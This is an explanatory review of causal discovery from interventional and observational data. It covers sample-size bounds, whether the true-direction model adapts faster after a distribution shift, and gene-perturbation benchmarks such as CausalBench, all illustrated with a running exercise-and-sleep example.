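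### Normally distributed variables

With observational data alone, the posterior probability of the true direction settles at a value that depends on the priors. Lungu and colleagues show what happens when we add hard interventions that set one variable to a fixed value. Let N be the total number of samples and η the share of them that are observational. The posterior probability of a wrong answer then falls roughly like

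e^(−N·D)

where D depends on η and on which variable we set.

Suppose that X causes Y, X has variance v, and Y = wX + noise, where the noise has variance s. If we intervene on the cause and set X to a, the rate is

D = ½ ln[η(w²v + s) + (1 − η)(w²a² + s)] − (η/2) ln(w²v + s) − ((1 − η)/2) ln s

If we intervene on the effect and set Y to b, the rate is

D = ½ ln[1 − η²w²v / (η(w²v + s) + (1 − η)b²)] + (η/2) ln[(w²v + s)/s]

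In the example Y = X + noise, where X and the noise have variance 1, setting each variable one standard deviation above its mean gives these rates:

| Observational share | Intervening on the cause | Intervening on the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.347 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.312 | 0.032 |
| 50% | 0.173 | 0.107 |
| 90% | 0.035 | 0.052 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Both rates are zero with purely observational data because the two directions fit equally well. The rate for intervening on the effect is also zero with purely interventional data. If intervening on sleep leaves exercise unchanged, the two might be unrelated, or sleep might have a tiny effect on exercise. Observational data rule out these explanations by showing that exercise and sleep are strongly correlated. We therefore need both kinds of data when we intervene on the effect. Since we don't know in advance which variable is the effect, it is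 safer to collect both kinds.

The rate of 0.347 in the first row assumes that part of the baseline is already known, because the models fix the means of both variables at zero. If we didn't know the usual average for sleep, we could learn nothing about direction by setting everyone's exercise to the same value unless we also had a baseline survey.

#### When the intervention has no effect

Castelletti and Consonni (2022), in *Bayesian sample size determination for causal discovery*, show how slowly evidence builds up when the test ignores the baseline correlation. They intervene on X by drawing its values at random, then compare the hypothesis that Y is independent of X, which means that Y→X is right, with the hypothesis that it is not. For n samples with correlation r, the Bayes factor for independence is

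g(n) × (1 − r²)^((n−1)/2)

where g(n) is close to √(2n/π).

If X causes Y and r² is ½, the second factor shrinks exponentially with n, and 13 people are enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 for X→Y. If Y causes X, r will be near zero and the Bayes factor can grow only about as fast as √n. Even with a correlation of exactly zero, it takes 628 people to reach 20 to 1 for Y→X, because a very weak effect of X on Y would produce almost the same data.

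Using the baseline in the test removes most of this difficulty. In the table above, a half-and-half mixture has a rate of 0.107 when we intervene on the effect, so roughly 28 samples in total should give the same odds.

Castelletti and Consonni use observational data to plan the experiment. They estimate from these data how large the effect is likely to be, then choose the smallest sample that has a high enough chance of giving strong evidence for the right direction. On the scale they use, a Bayes factor between 10 and 30 counts as strong.

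#### What an extra observational sample is worth

Lungu and colleagues checked their theory in a simulation. For an intervention on the cause, the exponents were 0.53, 0.30 and 0.07 when observational samples made up 10%, 50% and 90% of the total. If both kinds of sample cost the same, replacing interventional samples with observational ones would therefore slow the analysis down a lot.

However, interventional samples usually cost far more than observational ones. Dividing each exponent by the interventional share gives about 0.59, 0.60 and 0.7 nats per interventional sample. For a fixed number of interventional samples, adding observational ones speeds up the analysis, but only modestly here. Lungu and colleagues found gains ranging from slight to large, depending on the parameters.

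Even when observational samples are as hard to collect as interventional ones, they can be worth including if the intervention changes the cause only slightly. In the example Y = X + noise, suppose we set X a quarter of a standard deviation above its mean. The rate is 0.030 with purely interventional data, but 0.044 if 31% of the samples are observational. Setting X so close to its mean barely changes the average of Y. But if X causes Y, holding X fixed also halves the variance of Y, from 2 to 1, and we can detect that only if we know the baseline variance, which the observational samples let us estimate.

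*Jointly interventional and observational data (2013)* points out that a single sample can be enough if we set the cause far from its usual value. In the same example, with a known baseline, setting X to a gives an average of a²/4 + 0.097 nats of evidence per sample for the true direction. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about nine samples when a is one standard deviation, and one sample is enough on average when a is four. This assumes the relationship stays linear, but people who suddenly exercise four standard deviations more than usual may sleep badly because they are injured.

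#### Choosing interventions along the way

Xu and Zhang's method, FOCUS, starts with no data and fits a linear model with Gaussian noise after each sample. It then finds the alternative model that is hardest to distinguish from the current one, and shifts sampling towards the interventions that best separate the two. It stops when the evidence is strong enough.

They prove that it is enough to consider the highest and lowest values we can set for each variable, because the information from an intervention is a convex function of the value. When δ is small, the average number of samples grows in proportion to ln(1/δ), as in the lower bound, though possibly with a larger constant. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.25% would therefore roughly double the number of samples. FOCUS also has to estimate the sizes of the effects, which can take longer than finding their direction.

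*Adaptive Online Experimental Design for Causal Discovery (2024)* had already proposed a similar method for choosing interventions and deciding when to stop. According to Xu and Zhang, it assumes unlimited observational data and variables with finitely many values.

### Continuous variables with a hidden confounder

Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Closeness Testing for Continuous Distributions*, consider the same three structures as Acharya and colleagues, but for continuous variables whose relationship need not be linear. X and Y can each consist of d numbers, such as several measurements of sleep.

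No test can work for every pair of continuous distributions, because the differences between them could be too fine for any finite sample to detect. Jamshidi and colleagues therefore assume that the densities are smooth and stay above some positive minimum. A number β describes the smoothness, with larger values for smoother densities. If the mutual information between X and Y is greater than ε, the number of samples of each kind is at most of order

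1/ε^τ, where τ is the larger of 2 and 1 + d/(2β)

For a single pair of reasonably smooth variables, τ is 2. With six measurements for each variable and β = 1, τ is 4, so halving ε multiplies the required sample by 16.

The test estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of Y with and without the intervention. It uses half the data to estimate the two densities and the other half to correct the main error in the resulting divergence estimate. Plugging in the estimated densities without this correction requires more data unless the densities are very smooth.

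Here ε measures mutual information, whereas in Acharya and colleagues' bounds it measures total variation distance, so the two 1/ε² rates are not comparable. The exercise table has a total variation distance of 0.2 but a mutual information of only 0.086 nats. When dependence is weak, mutual information is often roughly proportional to the square of the distance, so 1/ε² in mutual information can mean 1/ε⁴ in total variation distance.

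Jamshidi and colleagues also prove a bound of the same order for interventional data alone, using comparisons between two interventions. Observational data may still help with continuous variables, because these are upper bounds that ignore constants. In the gym-pass example, the difference between a baseline of equal size and an unlimited one was also only a constant factor of two.

Neither team considers a confounder alongside a real effect. P(Y|do(X=x)) may then differ from both P(Y|X=x) and P(Y), and a confounder that works against the effect could make the change in Y much smaller than the observed dependence suggests.

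### Soft interventions

All of these theorems assume hard interventions. Acharya and colleagues say they hope to extend their theory to soft ones, but a comparable theorem for soft interventions on a pair of measured variables does not seem to exist yet.

The closest recent work deals with related problems. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove finite-sample guarantees when each intervention may change several unknown targets, but the variables in their causal graph are hidden and must be reconstructed from other measurements. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) assumes that any change in a mechanism is larger than a minimum Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without such a minimum, a change could be too small to detect in any realistic sample.

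The gym-pass calculation covers a soft intervention, but only for an unconfounded pair. If X causes Y, the evidence per person is the divergence between the new and old distributions of Y, whatever values the variables can take. A soft intervention on exercise often changes sleep less than a hard one because many people don't change how much they exercise. If the passes changed the behaviour of only 4% of the population instead of 40%, the study would need about 5,400 people instead of 53.

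## Simulations: does the model with the true direction adapt faster?

Bengio and colleagues proposed comparing how quickly the two models adapt to a change, rather than comparing them once fully fitted. We train both on data from before the change, then give both a few examples from after it and see which recovers sooner. We don't need to know which variable the change targeted.

### Relearning after the gym passes

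Suppose exercise causes sleep, and both models have learned the baseline table exactly. The gym passes then raise the share of people who exercise from 40% to 80%. Before any update, both models still assign the old probabilities to every combination of answers, so both have a log loss of 1.412 nats on the new survey. The lowest possible loss is 1.078 nats.

Refitting P(X) alone brings the X→Y model all the way down to 1.078, while refitting P(Y) alone brings the Y→X model down only to 1.356, because its P(X|Y) is also out of date.

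In practice, models usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose each model stores its three probabilities as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and each step uses the average gradient for the new population with a learning rate of 1. The log losses are then:

| Steps | X→Y model | Y→X model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.412 | 1.412 |
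| 5 | 1.105 | 1.184 |
| 10 | 1.081 | 1.120 |
| Unlimited | 1.078 | 1.078 |

The gap eventually closes because both models can represent the new table. Any evidence about direction has to come from the early steps.

#### Why the true-direction model has less to relearn

Bengio and colleagues prove that the average gradient is zero for any part of a model that has the right causes, that the model learned correctly, and that the intervention left unchanged. In the X→Y model, P(Y=1|X=1) is such a part. Each exerciser who sleeps well pushes its log-odds up by 0.25, and each one who sleeps badly pushes them down by 0.75. Three quarters of exercisers still sleep well after the passes, so the average push is

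0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

In the Y→X model, P(Y=1) starts at 0.5 but two thirds of people now sleep well, so the average push is 2/3 × 0.5 − 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.167.

The proposition applies only to averages. A single bad sleeper still moves the parameter, so a model updated on only a few examples can drift slightly from a mechanism it had already learned.

Bengio and colleagues then count the parameters each model has to relearn. If both variables have N values and only P(X) changes, the true-direction model has to relearn N − 1 parameters and the reversed model N² − 1. For ten values, that is 9 versus 99. They argue that the number of examples a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters it has to relearn, so the true-direction model should recover faster. If P(Y|X) changed instead, the count would be 90 versus 99, and they expect a smaller advantage.

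### Turning speed into a belief

The method stores a single number γ and assigns X→Y a probability of σ(γ) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ), which is 50% when γ is 0.

Each intervention starts an episode. Both models predict a small batch of new examples, update their parameters, predict the next batch, and so on. Let L(X→Y) and L(Y→X) be the products of the probabilities that each model gave to the examples along the way. A model that adapts quickly has a higher product. The method then takes one step of gradient descent on

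−ln [σ(γ) L(X→Y) + (1 − σ(γ)) L(Y→X)]

The gradient is σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ = ln L(X→Y) − ln L(Y→X).

If γ is 0 and Δ is 1, the gradient is 0.5 − 0.731 = −0.231. With a learning rate of 1, γ rises to 0.231 and the belief to 56%. Bayes' rule would give 73% after the same episode, so each update moves the belief part of the way towards the Bayesian answer.

A positive average Δ does not guarantee that the belief converges to 1, although Bengio and colleagues state that it does. Their proof assumes that the weighted average of the two likelihoods is never smaller than L(Y→X), which is false whenever the Y→X model has the higher likelihood. If Δ is 2 in half of the episodes and −1 in the other half, its average is positive, but the belief settles at about 71%.

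If the X→Y model has the same tiny advantage in every episode, the belief will eventually reach 1. A belief near 1 therefore shows that the X→Y model consistently learns faster, but it is not the probability that X causes Y.

### The first results

In the main experiment, both variables had ten values and X was always the cause. Bengio and colleagues drew 100 initial distributions at random and changed P(X) in 100 ways for each, making 10,000 runs. The model with the true direction typically adapted faster. The gap in log-likelihood was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and the two models eventually reached the same level.

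The simulations also tested the belief update, using 20 new examples per episode. Belief in the true direction rose from 50% to nearly 100% within 500 episodes, whether each variable had 10 or 100 possible values. When neural networks represented the distributions, the method recovered the graph in 50 to 100 episodes. It also worked when the relationship was a randomly drawn curve with added noise, and for linear relationships between normally distributed vectors.

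These results support the parameter-counting argument, but every intervention in them was on the cause.

### Distance instead of parameter counts

Le Priol and colleagues, who include Bengio, found the parameter-counting argument incomplete. The standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, which updates on one example or a small batch at a time, typically do not depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on how far the parameters have to move. For variables with finitely many values, the guarantee after T examples is

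average excess log loss ≤ (δ/c + cB²) / (2√T)

Here δ is the squared distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, c sets the learning rate, and B is a bound on the size of the gradients. B is the same for both models, so their upper bounds differ mainly in δ. These are only upper bounds, but in simulations, models with a smaller δ tended to have a lower loss after 100 examples.

In the exercise example, the passes raise the odds of exercising from 2:3 to 4:1, which is a factor of six. By Bayes' rule, they also multiply the odds by six among good sleepers (from 1.5 to 9) and among bad sleepers (from 0.25 to 1.5). Measured in log-odds, the squared distances are

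- X→Y: (ln 6)² = 3.21
- Y→X: 2 × (ln 6)² + (ln 2)² = 6.90

The (ln 2)² is for P(Y), whose odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1.

The same reasoning applies when the variables take K values. A change in P(X) shifts the parameters for P(X|Y) by the same amount for every value of Y, so a change made once in the X→Y model must be made K times in the Y→X model. Le Priol and colleagues use this to prove that, when the intervention is on the cause, δ is at least K times as large for the reversed model as for the correct one.

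### When the reversed model adapts faster

Interventions on the effect do not have such a guarantee. Le Priol and colleagues study hard ones, which make the effect independent of the cause. They show that

δ(true direction) − δ(reversed) = (K − 1) × (d² − R²)

where d is the distance between the effect's new parameters and a central point, and both that point and the radius R depend on the baseline. The true-direction model starts closer to its new optimum only if the intervention lands inside this radius.

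Suppose exercise (X) causes sleep (Y), and a strong sleeping pill makes the same share of people sleep well whether or not they exercise. The X→Y model has the shorter distance only if that share is between about 52% and 67%. If the pill makes 90% of people sleep well, the squared distances are 9.56 for the X→Y model and 6.45 for the Y→X model, so the Y→X model should adapt faster.

Soft interventions can have the same problem. In the earlier example, free earplugs raised the share of good sleepers to 90% among exercisers and 65% among others. The squared distance is then 2.93 for the X→Y model and 1.52 for the Y→X model, even though exercise still affects sleep.

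#### The gym passes favour X→Y either way

Now suppose that sleep causes exercise. The gym passes are then a soft intervention on the effect. With the same learning rule as before, and the numbers from the earlier example in which 90% of good sleepers and 70% of bad sleepers exercise after the passes, the log losses are:

| Steps | X→Y model (reversed) | Y→X model (true direction) |
|---|---|---|
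| 0 | 1.566 | 1.566 |
| 5 | 1.200 | 1.289 |
| 10 | 1.167 | 1.204 |
| Unlimited | 1.161 | 1.161 |

The reversed model adapts faster. It mostly has to learn that more people exercise, which it stores in one parameter that every new answer helps to correct. The Y→X model has to learn separately that exercise has become more common among good sleepers and among bad sleepers, and only half of the answers help with each.

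The X→Y model therefore adapts faster after the passes whether exercise causes sleep or sleep causes exercise. Choosing the faster model as the true one would give the same answer in both cases, and that answer would be wrong in one of them.

### Simulations with interventions on both variables

Le Priol and colleagues tested variables with 20 values, using 100 baseline distributions for each way of drawing them. They tuned the learning rate separately for each model so that neither had an unfair advantage.

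The simulations drew the baselines from the dense and sparse priors described earlier. Only the dense prior leaves a clue to the causal direction in the baseline data. The sparse prior produces conditional distributions that put most of their probability on a few values.

| Baseline | Intervention on the cause | Hard intervention on the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dense prior | True-direction model clearly faster | Reversed model faster |
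| Sparse prior | True-direction model slightly faster | No consistent winner |

With the dense prior, the gap between the two models was wider for interventions on the cause than for interventions on the effect. When Le Priol and colleagues averaged over five interventions of each kind, the true-direction model still adapted faster. With the sparse prior, the same averaging did not show this advantage. Interventions on the effect produced losses about ten times as large as interventions on the cause, and these larger losses masked the true-direction model's small advantage after interventions on the cause.

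In other simulations, P(Y|X) changed for only one value of X. The true-direction model then has far fewer parameters to change, so the parameter count predicts that it will adapt much faster. But the distance the parameters must move is on a similar scale in both models. The true-direction model showed no significant advantage, which is evidence that adaptation speed depends on this distance rather than on the parameter count.

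For normally distributed vectors with ten components, the true-direction model had a slight advantage after interventions on the cause. After interventions on the effect, the two models learned at the same speed. The guarantee for interventions on the cause is also weaker here, because the reversed model is always at least as far from its optimum as the true-direction model in one standard parameterisation, but not in the one the simulations used for learning.

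Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models*, added an observed third variable, such as gender, that affects both the cause and the effect. Changing only this variable's distribution favoured neither model. Interventions on the cause again gave the true-direction model an advantage of at least K in squared distance, while interventions on the effect could favour either model.

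*Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) re-examined the method of Bengio and colleagues and found that adaptation speed correlated with an asymmetry in how the distributions shifted, which points to the same weakness. In the gym-pass example, the model that starts with P(X) adapts faster because the distribution of exercise shifts most.

### Speed without any intervention

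The true-direction model also had an early lead when Bengio and colleagues trained both models on a single distribution. This seems to suggest that observational data can reveal the direction after all, if we stop training early.

The model with the true direction may adapt faster because it starts closer to the parameters it must learn. Suppose both models begin with every probability at 50% and learn the exercise table. The squared distance from the starting parameters to the fitted ones is 1.85 for the X→Y model and 2.09 for the Y→X model, so the X→Y model has a small head start. It would have the same head start if sleep caused exercise, because the table would be the same. In the experiment, the true-direction model probably got its advantage from the clue left by uniformly drawn mechanisms.

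If the mechanism is restricted, early training could still provide evidence about causal direction. Tamim (2026), in *Causal Direction from Convergence Time*, assumes that the effect is a one-to-one nonlinear function of the cause, plus independent noise. The method trains one neural network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, stopping each when its mean squared error falls below a threshold. It then labels the input of the faster network as the cause.

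The results varied with the function:

| Relationship | Correct out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Sine curve | 30 |
| Exponential curve | 30 |
| Cubic, both variables standardised | 26 |
| Cubic, original units | 6 |
| Linear with normal noise | 0 |

In the linear case, both networks took nearly the same number of steps, as expected from the symmetry of linear Gaussian models. The score of zero therefore reflects ties rather than 30 wrong answers. The cubic results show that changing the units can reverse the answer, as it did for other comparisons of prediction error.

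Tamim's proof that the true direction is always faster relies on the reversed network having a higher minimum loss. Tamim asserts this without proving it, and it is not always true. Suppose X is spread almost evenly between −1 and 1, and Y = X + 0.2X³ plus a little noise. Once both variables are standardised, the minimum loss is about 7% lower for predicting X from Y than for predicting Y from X.

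Tamim also reports 96% accuracy on the Tübingen pairs, far above the 70% to 80% that the best other methods reach on the same data. In that test, a network reached the threshold only if it explained more than 95% of the variance, which is impossible for many real pairs. If neither network reaches the threshold within the limit of 10,000 steps, they tie. Most pairs scored close to zero, so the reported accuracy may depend heavily on how the test counted ties.

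### Comparing losses before and after the change

If the useful information is in what changed, the models may not need to relearn anything. Li, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations*, measure how much each conditional distribution's log loss rises when the data change. Their score is

(rise for P(X|Y)) − (rise for P(Y|X))

and a positive score favours X→Y. After the gym passes, if exercise causes sleep, the loss of P(X|Y) rises by 0.133 nats and that of P(Y|X) falls by 0.030, so the score is 0.162.

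They repeated the ten-value experiment with 100 random seeds. Their method reached 100% accuracy after 3 iterations, compared with 33 for the original method, and took 5 milliseconds instead of 165. It was also more robust when the model for P(X) had a complicated hidden structure and was therefore slow to relearn. In that case, the model with the wrong causal direction could adapt faster even though the intervention was on the cause.

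However, the score contains less information about causes than it appears to. Before any update, both models have the same total loss, which is the sum of a marginal and a conditional part. The score is therefore equal to

(rise for P(X)) − (rise for P(Y))

and depends only on the marginals. If sleep causes exercise, the passes change P(X) in the same way and leave P(Y) alone, so the score is again 0.162 and again favours X→Y. Li and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the mechanism of the effect does not change.

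Their score can be wrong even under this assumption. Suppose exercise causes sleep, and gym closures reduce the share of people who exercise from 40% to 10%. Exercise becomes easier to predict, so the loss of P(X) falls, while the loss of P(Y) stays at 0.693. The score is −0.122, which wrongly favours the model where sleep causes exercise. Li and colleagues acknowledge this bias but expect it to be small in practice, and the score always gave the right direction in their tests.

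They also describe a version without this bias, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each conditional has moved, instead of how much its loss has risen. The same cancellation applies, so the difference between the two conditional divergences equals the divergence for P(X) minus the divergence for P(Y). If only the cause's mechanism changes, the effect's marginal cannot move further than the cause's, so this version never favors the wrong direction. If only the effect's mechanism changes, the cause's marginal does not move, so this version never favors the correct direction.

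### Inferring the target first

*Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions* (Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2019) adds a step that can handle interventions on the effect. The method first learns the mechanisms from baseline data. When new data arrive, it treats the variable whose log-likelihood has fallen most as the target of the intervention. It then excludes the target and compares how well each graph predicts the other variables, without relearning the mechanisms.

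The exercise example shows why this helps. After the passes, the loss rises most for exercise in both models, whichever variable is the cause. The method therefore ignores exercise and compares the losses for sleep:

| What is true | X→Y model, using P(Y given X) | Y→X model, using P(Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise causes sleep | 0.577 | 0.693 |
| Sleep causes exercise | 0.730 | 0.693 |

The true-direction model now does better in both cases. This is essentially the earlier test for a known target, except that the target has to be guessed.

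In simulations with interventions on randomly chosen variables, the method's guess of which variable was the target was right 95% of the time with three variables and 71% with eight, compared with 33% and 12.5% for random guessing. The learned graphs were much worse when the target was picked at random or not picked at all, even with three variables. With the inferred targets, the method recovered most simulated graphs of up to 13 variables without errors. It did poorly on the largest graph in which every pair of variables was joined by an arrow.

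The guess is still only a rule of thumb. When the gym closures reduce exercise to 10%, exercise becomes easier to predict, so the rule wrongly picks sleep as the target. Comparing the losses for exercise, 0.551 for the X→Y model and 0.487 for the Y→X model, then gives the wrong direction. Measuring how far each distribution has moved would avoid this particular mistake. Newer methods such as SCOUT, described earlier, do not need this separate guess.

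### What a faster model reveals

The first experiments assumed that every intervention was on the cause. Under that assumption, knowing which variable was intervened on is enough to know the direction, and the speed of adaptation is a reasonable way to identify that variable. But the assumption doesn't help with the gym passes. We already know that they target exercise, so assuming that they target the cause would mean assuming that exercise is the cause.

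Intervening on both variables may not solve the problem. Suppose we give out gym passes in one experiment and earplugs in another, and add up the squared distances. Suppose also that, if sleep is the cause, the earplugs raise the share of good sleepers to 75%, as before.

| What is true | X→Y model | Y→X model |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise causes sleep | 6.14 | 8.42 |
| Sleep causes exercise | 6.67 | 9.41 |

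The X→Y model has less to relearn in both cases because the passes change exercise more than the earplugs change sleep. Averaging over interventions on both variables can reveal the direction, as it did in the simulations with the dense prior, but the result depends on the baseline and on how strong the interventions are.

A model that adapts faster can still be useful for prediction. If gym prices keep changing and we need up-to-date forecasts from small surveys, the X→Y factorisation may be the better choice even if sleep causes exercise. To find the cause, we have to check whether P(Y) or P(Y|X) stayed the same after the passes.

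## Experiments on genes, patients and physical devices

Biologists can run experiments like the gym-pass and earplug ones on hundreds of genes at once. A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and the amount of RNA is the gene's expression. If the expression of genes A and B is correlated, A may regulate B, B may regulate A, or something else may regulate both.

### Silencing one gene, then the other

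CRISPR interference lowers a gene's expression without cutting its DNA. A short guide molecule leads a disabled Cas9 protein to the start of the gene, where it interferes with copying the gene into RNA. Expression usually falls without reaching zero, and the remaining expression can still respond to the gene's regulators, so this is a soft intervention. RNA interference, which destroys RNA copies the cell has already made, is soft for the same reason. Yang and colleagues point out that even deleting a gene with active Cas9, which is meant to be a hard intervention, may work in only some of the cells.

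In a Perturb-seq experiment, each cell typically receives a guide for one gene, and researchers then measure the expression of thousands of genes in every cell. Cells whose guide has no target provide the baseline. For any two genes A and B, the possible results are:

| What is true | After silencing A | After silencing B |
|---|---|---|
| A affects B | B changes | A stays the same |
| B affects A | B stays the same | A changes |
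| Something else affects both | B stays the same | A stays the same |
| A and B affect each other | B changes | A changes |

Suppose untreated cells have on average 10 copies of A and 20 of B. The guide for A lowers A to 4 and B to 14, while the guide for B lowers B to 8 and leaves A at 10. A therefore affects B. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (Han, Vo and Brown, 2025) treats each guide as an instrument, like the gym passes. In a linear model, dividing the change in B by the change in A under the guide for A gives the right effect, one copy of B per copy of A, despite confounders such as the stage of the cell cycle.

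The effect may still pass through other genes. A common way of removing such indirect effects is to delete an arrow whenever a longer path connects the same two variables. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas, 2021) shows that this does not generally recover the true graph. For example, if A affects C both directly and through B, the rule deletes the real arrow from A to C.

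Han and colleagues use the sizes of the effects instead. In a linear model without feedback, let G be the matrix of direct effects and R the matrix of total effects. Then

R = (I − G)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the total effects are 0.5 for A on B, 0.4 for B on C, and 0.2 for A on C. The path through B accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so A has no direct effect on C. If the total effect of A on C were 0.5, the direct effect would be 0.3.

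They applied this to 521 genes in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells, and computed a probability for every possible arrow. On a log scale, the probabilities from two independent screens had a correlation of 0.57. The results are therefore partly reproducible, but errors repeated in both screens, such as a guide hitting the same unintended gene, would also raise the correlation. Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure*, inferred a larger network of 788 genes from one of these screens.

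### Tests on small networks

Yang and colleagues tested their algorithm for soft interventions on two biological data sets. The first has 5,846 measurements of proteins and lipids from human immune cells, some of which were treated with chemicals that strongly inhibit or activate particular proteins. Their algorithm and the older version that assumes hard interventions did about equally well. Both recovered the directions in the accepted network better than GIES, the algorithm that Hauser and Bühlmann introduced for interventional data.

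The second data set covers 24 genes that regulate other genes. It has 992 baseline measurements and 13,435 from cells in which Cas9 targeted one of eight genes for deletion. Nobody knows the true network, so Yang and colleagues left out one intervention at a time and predicted its effects. The two versions of the algorithm again performed similarly, which suggests the deletions were close to hard interventions. Neither test therefore shows how well the algorithm handles clearly soft interventions outside simulations.

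Both tests also compare interventional methods only with each other. In *PACER*, Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues (2026) compare them with observational methods on 11 proteins from the same immune-cell experiments. GIES is the interventional version of GES, an observational algorithm, and PACER can use observational or interventional data. The accepted network of these proteins has 17 arrows.

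| Method | Data | Correct arrows | Arrows predicted | Pairs with a wrongly predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GES | Observational | 6 | 38 | 51 |
| GIES | With interventions | 10 | 58 | 34 |
| PACER | Observational | 9 | 25 | 42 |
| PACER | With interventions | 10 | 24 | 31 |

The last column counts the pairs of proteins for which the graph wrongly predicts how intervening on one protein would affect the other. Interventional data reduced these errors by a third for GES and GIES and by a quarter for PACER. The share of predicted arrows that were correct rose only slightly, from 16% to 17% for GES and GIES and from 36% to 42% for PACER.

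Viñas Torné and colleagues warn that the accepted network is imperfect. It leaves out a possible feedback loop between two of the proteins, ERK and RAF, which a graph without cycles could not represent.

### CausalBench

Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) built *CausalBench*, a much larger test, from two Perturb-seq experiments. One covers 622 silenced genes in K562 cells and the other 383 in RPE1, a human retinal cell line. Each experiment has about 160,000 cells, including roughly 11,000 baseline cells.

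#### How the scoring works

Since nobody knows the true networks, CausalBench scores predictions against a fifth of the cells, which it withholds from the methods. For each predicted arrow from A to B, it compares B's expression in cells with A silenced to B's expression in baseline cells. It measures the difference by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far expression values have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If silencing A lowers B's expression by 0.4 in every cell, the distance is 0.4. The first score is the average distance over all predicted arrows, and higher is better.

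The second score, the false omission rate, covers pairs with no directed path from A to B in the predicted graph. It is the share of these pairs for which silencing A changes B significantly, so lower is better. Because the significance threshold is 5%, even a perfect graph would score about 5%.

Both scores test direction, since silencing A should not change B if causation runs only from B to A. However, neither distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. CausalBench also checks predictions against databases of known interactions, but most of these databases do not record direction.

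#### The first results

Methods that used interventional data did not outperform methods that didn't. GIES did no better than GES, although GIES had far more informative data. Viñas Torné and colleagues found similar results in 2026, with average distances of 0.152 for GIES and 0.163 for GES on K562, and 0.144 and 0.145 on RPE1.

One explanation is that GES and GIES could not handle hundreds of genes at once, so the benchmark split the genes into groups, ran the methods on each group and combined the results. According to Viñas Torné and colleagues, each group had 30 genes. With 622 genes in total, each gene shared a group with only 29 of the other 621, so the methods never considered about 95% of the pairs. Splitting the genes also creates confounders, because a gene that regulates two members of a group may be in a different group.

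Chevalley and colleagues mention several other problems. Genes often regulate each other in feedback loops, but most of the methods assume there are no loops. Cells in the same batch may influence each other, and researchers measure them at different stages of their growth cycle. For some genes, most of the measurements are zero, so the data are far from the normal distribution that several methods assume.

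#### Methods that compare the cells directly

In 2023, the benchmark's creators held a public competition to make better use of the interventions. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance on K562 for methods that received interventions on all the genes or on a quarter of them.

| Method | All interventions | A quarter |
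|---|---|---|
| Mean Difference, top 1,000 pairs | 0.590 | 0.401 |
| Guanlab, top 1,000 pairs | 0.495 | 0.354 |
| BetterBoost | 0.447 | 0.345 |
| SparseRC | 0.357 | 0.291 |
| DCDI-G | 0.183 | 0.175 |
| GIES | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| GRNBoost (no interventions) | 0.133 | – |

The first four methods came from the competition, and all of them improved markedly with more interventions. GIES barely improved with four times as many.

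Mean Difference reached the highest average distance with a simple method. It subtracts B's average expression in baseline cells from its average in cells with A silenced, then keeps the pairs with the largest absolute differences, without building a causal graph. In the invented example above, it would score A→B as 6 and B→A as 0.

The benchmark favours Mean Difference because it scores a predicted arrow by nearly the same quantity that the method uses to choose it. Testing on separate cells guards against chance differences, but the interventions are the same. A high score shows that silencing A reliably changes B, but not that the method could predict the effects of silencing a gene that nobody has silenced, which Mean Difference cannot attempt.

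Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*, added the competition's methods to the benchmark. These methods ranked highest on the two statistical scores, even with only a quarter of the interventions. Mean Difference and Guanlab also did well when evaluated against the databases, but BetterBoost and SparseRC did not.

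#### The same method with and without interventions

It is hard to isolate the value of the interventions by comparing different methods. Song, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PSGRN*, developed Guanlab, the competition winner, into a tool that works with or without interventional data. The tool first labels strongly correlated pairs of genes as likely interactions, then trains a classifier to recognise such pairs from the genes' average expression before and after each intervention.

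On K562, the average Wasserstein distance of the method's top 1,000 pairs rose from 0.224 without interventions to 0.464 with all of them. The share of those pairs with a significant effect in the test cells rose from 69.5% to 99.5%. This is good evidence that interventions help, although here too the test covers interventions that were also in the training data.

Song and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the training and test data came from different interventions. Their method's average distance was more than twice that of GRNBoost, which suggests it had learned something that applies to other genes. The method still uses correlation, which is the same in both directions, to label its training examples.

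### When the true gene network is known

Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested five methods on simulated genes, where they could check every arrow. Their main score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, giving more weight to the first.

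With ten genes and no measurement noise, the interventional methods scored between 0.76 and 0.92. GRNBoost2, which does not explicitly use interventions, scored 0.53, partly because it often reversed the direction of regulation. It searches for genes whose expression predicts that of other genes, and if gene A regulates gene B, B's expression also helps predict A's.

The advantage shrank under realistic conditions. In a network of 40 genes with a few highly connected ones, GIES fell to 0.30. Adding noise like that of real RNA measurements hurt two of the best methods, AVICI and DCDI. Mean Difference barely changed and came out ahead in the larger network, but it reported indirect effects as direct ones.

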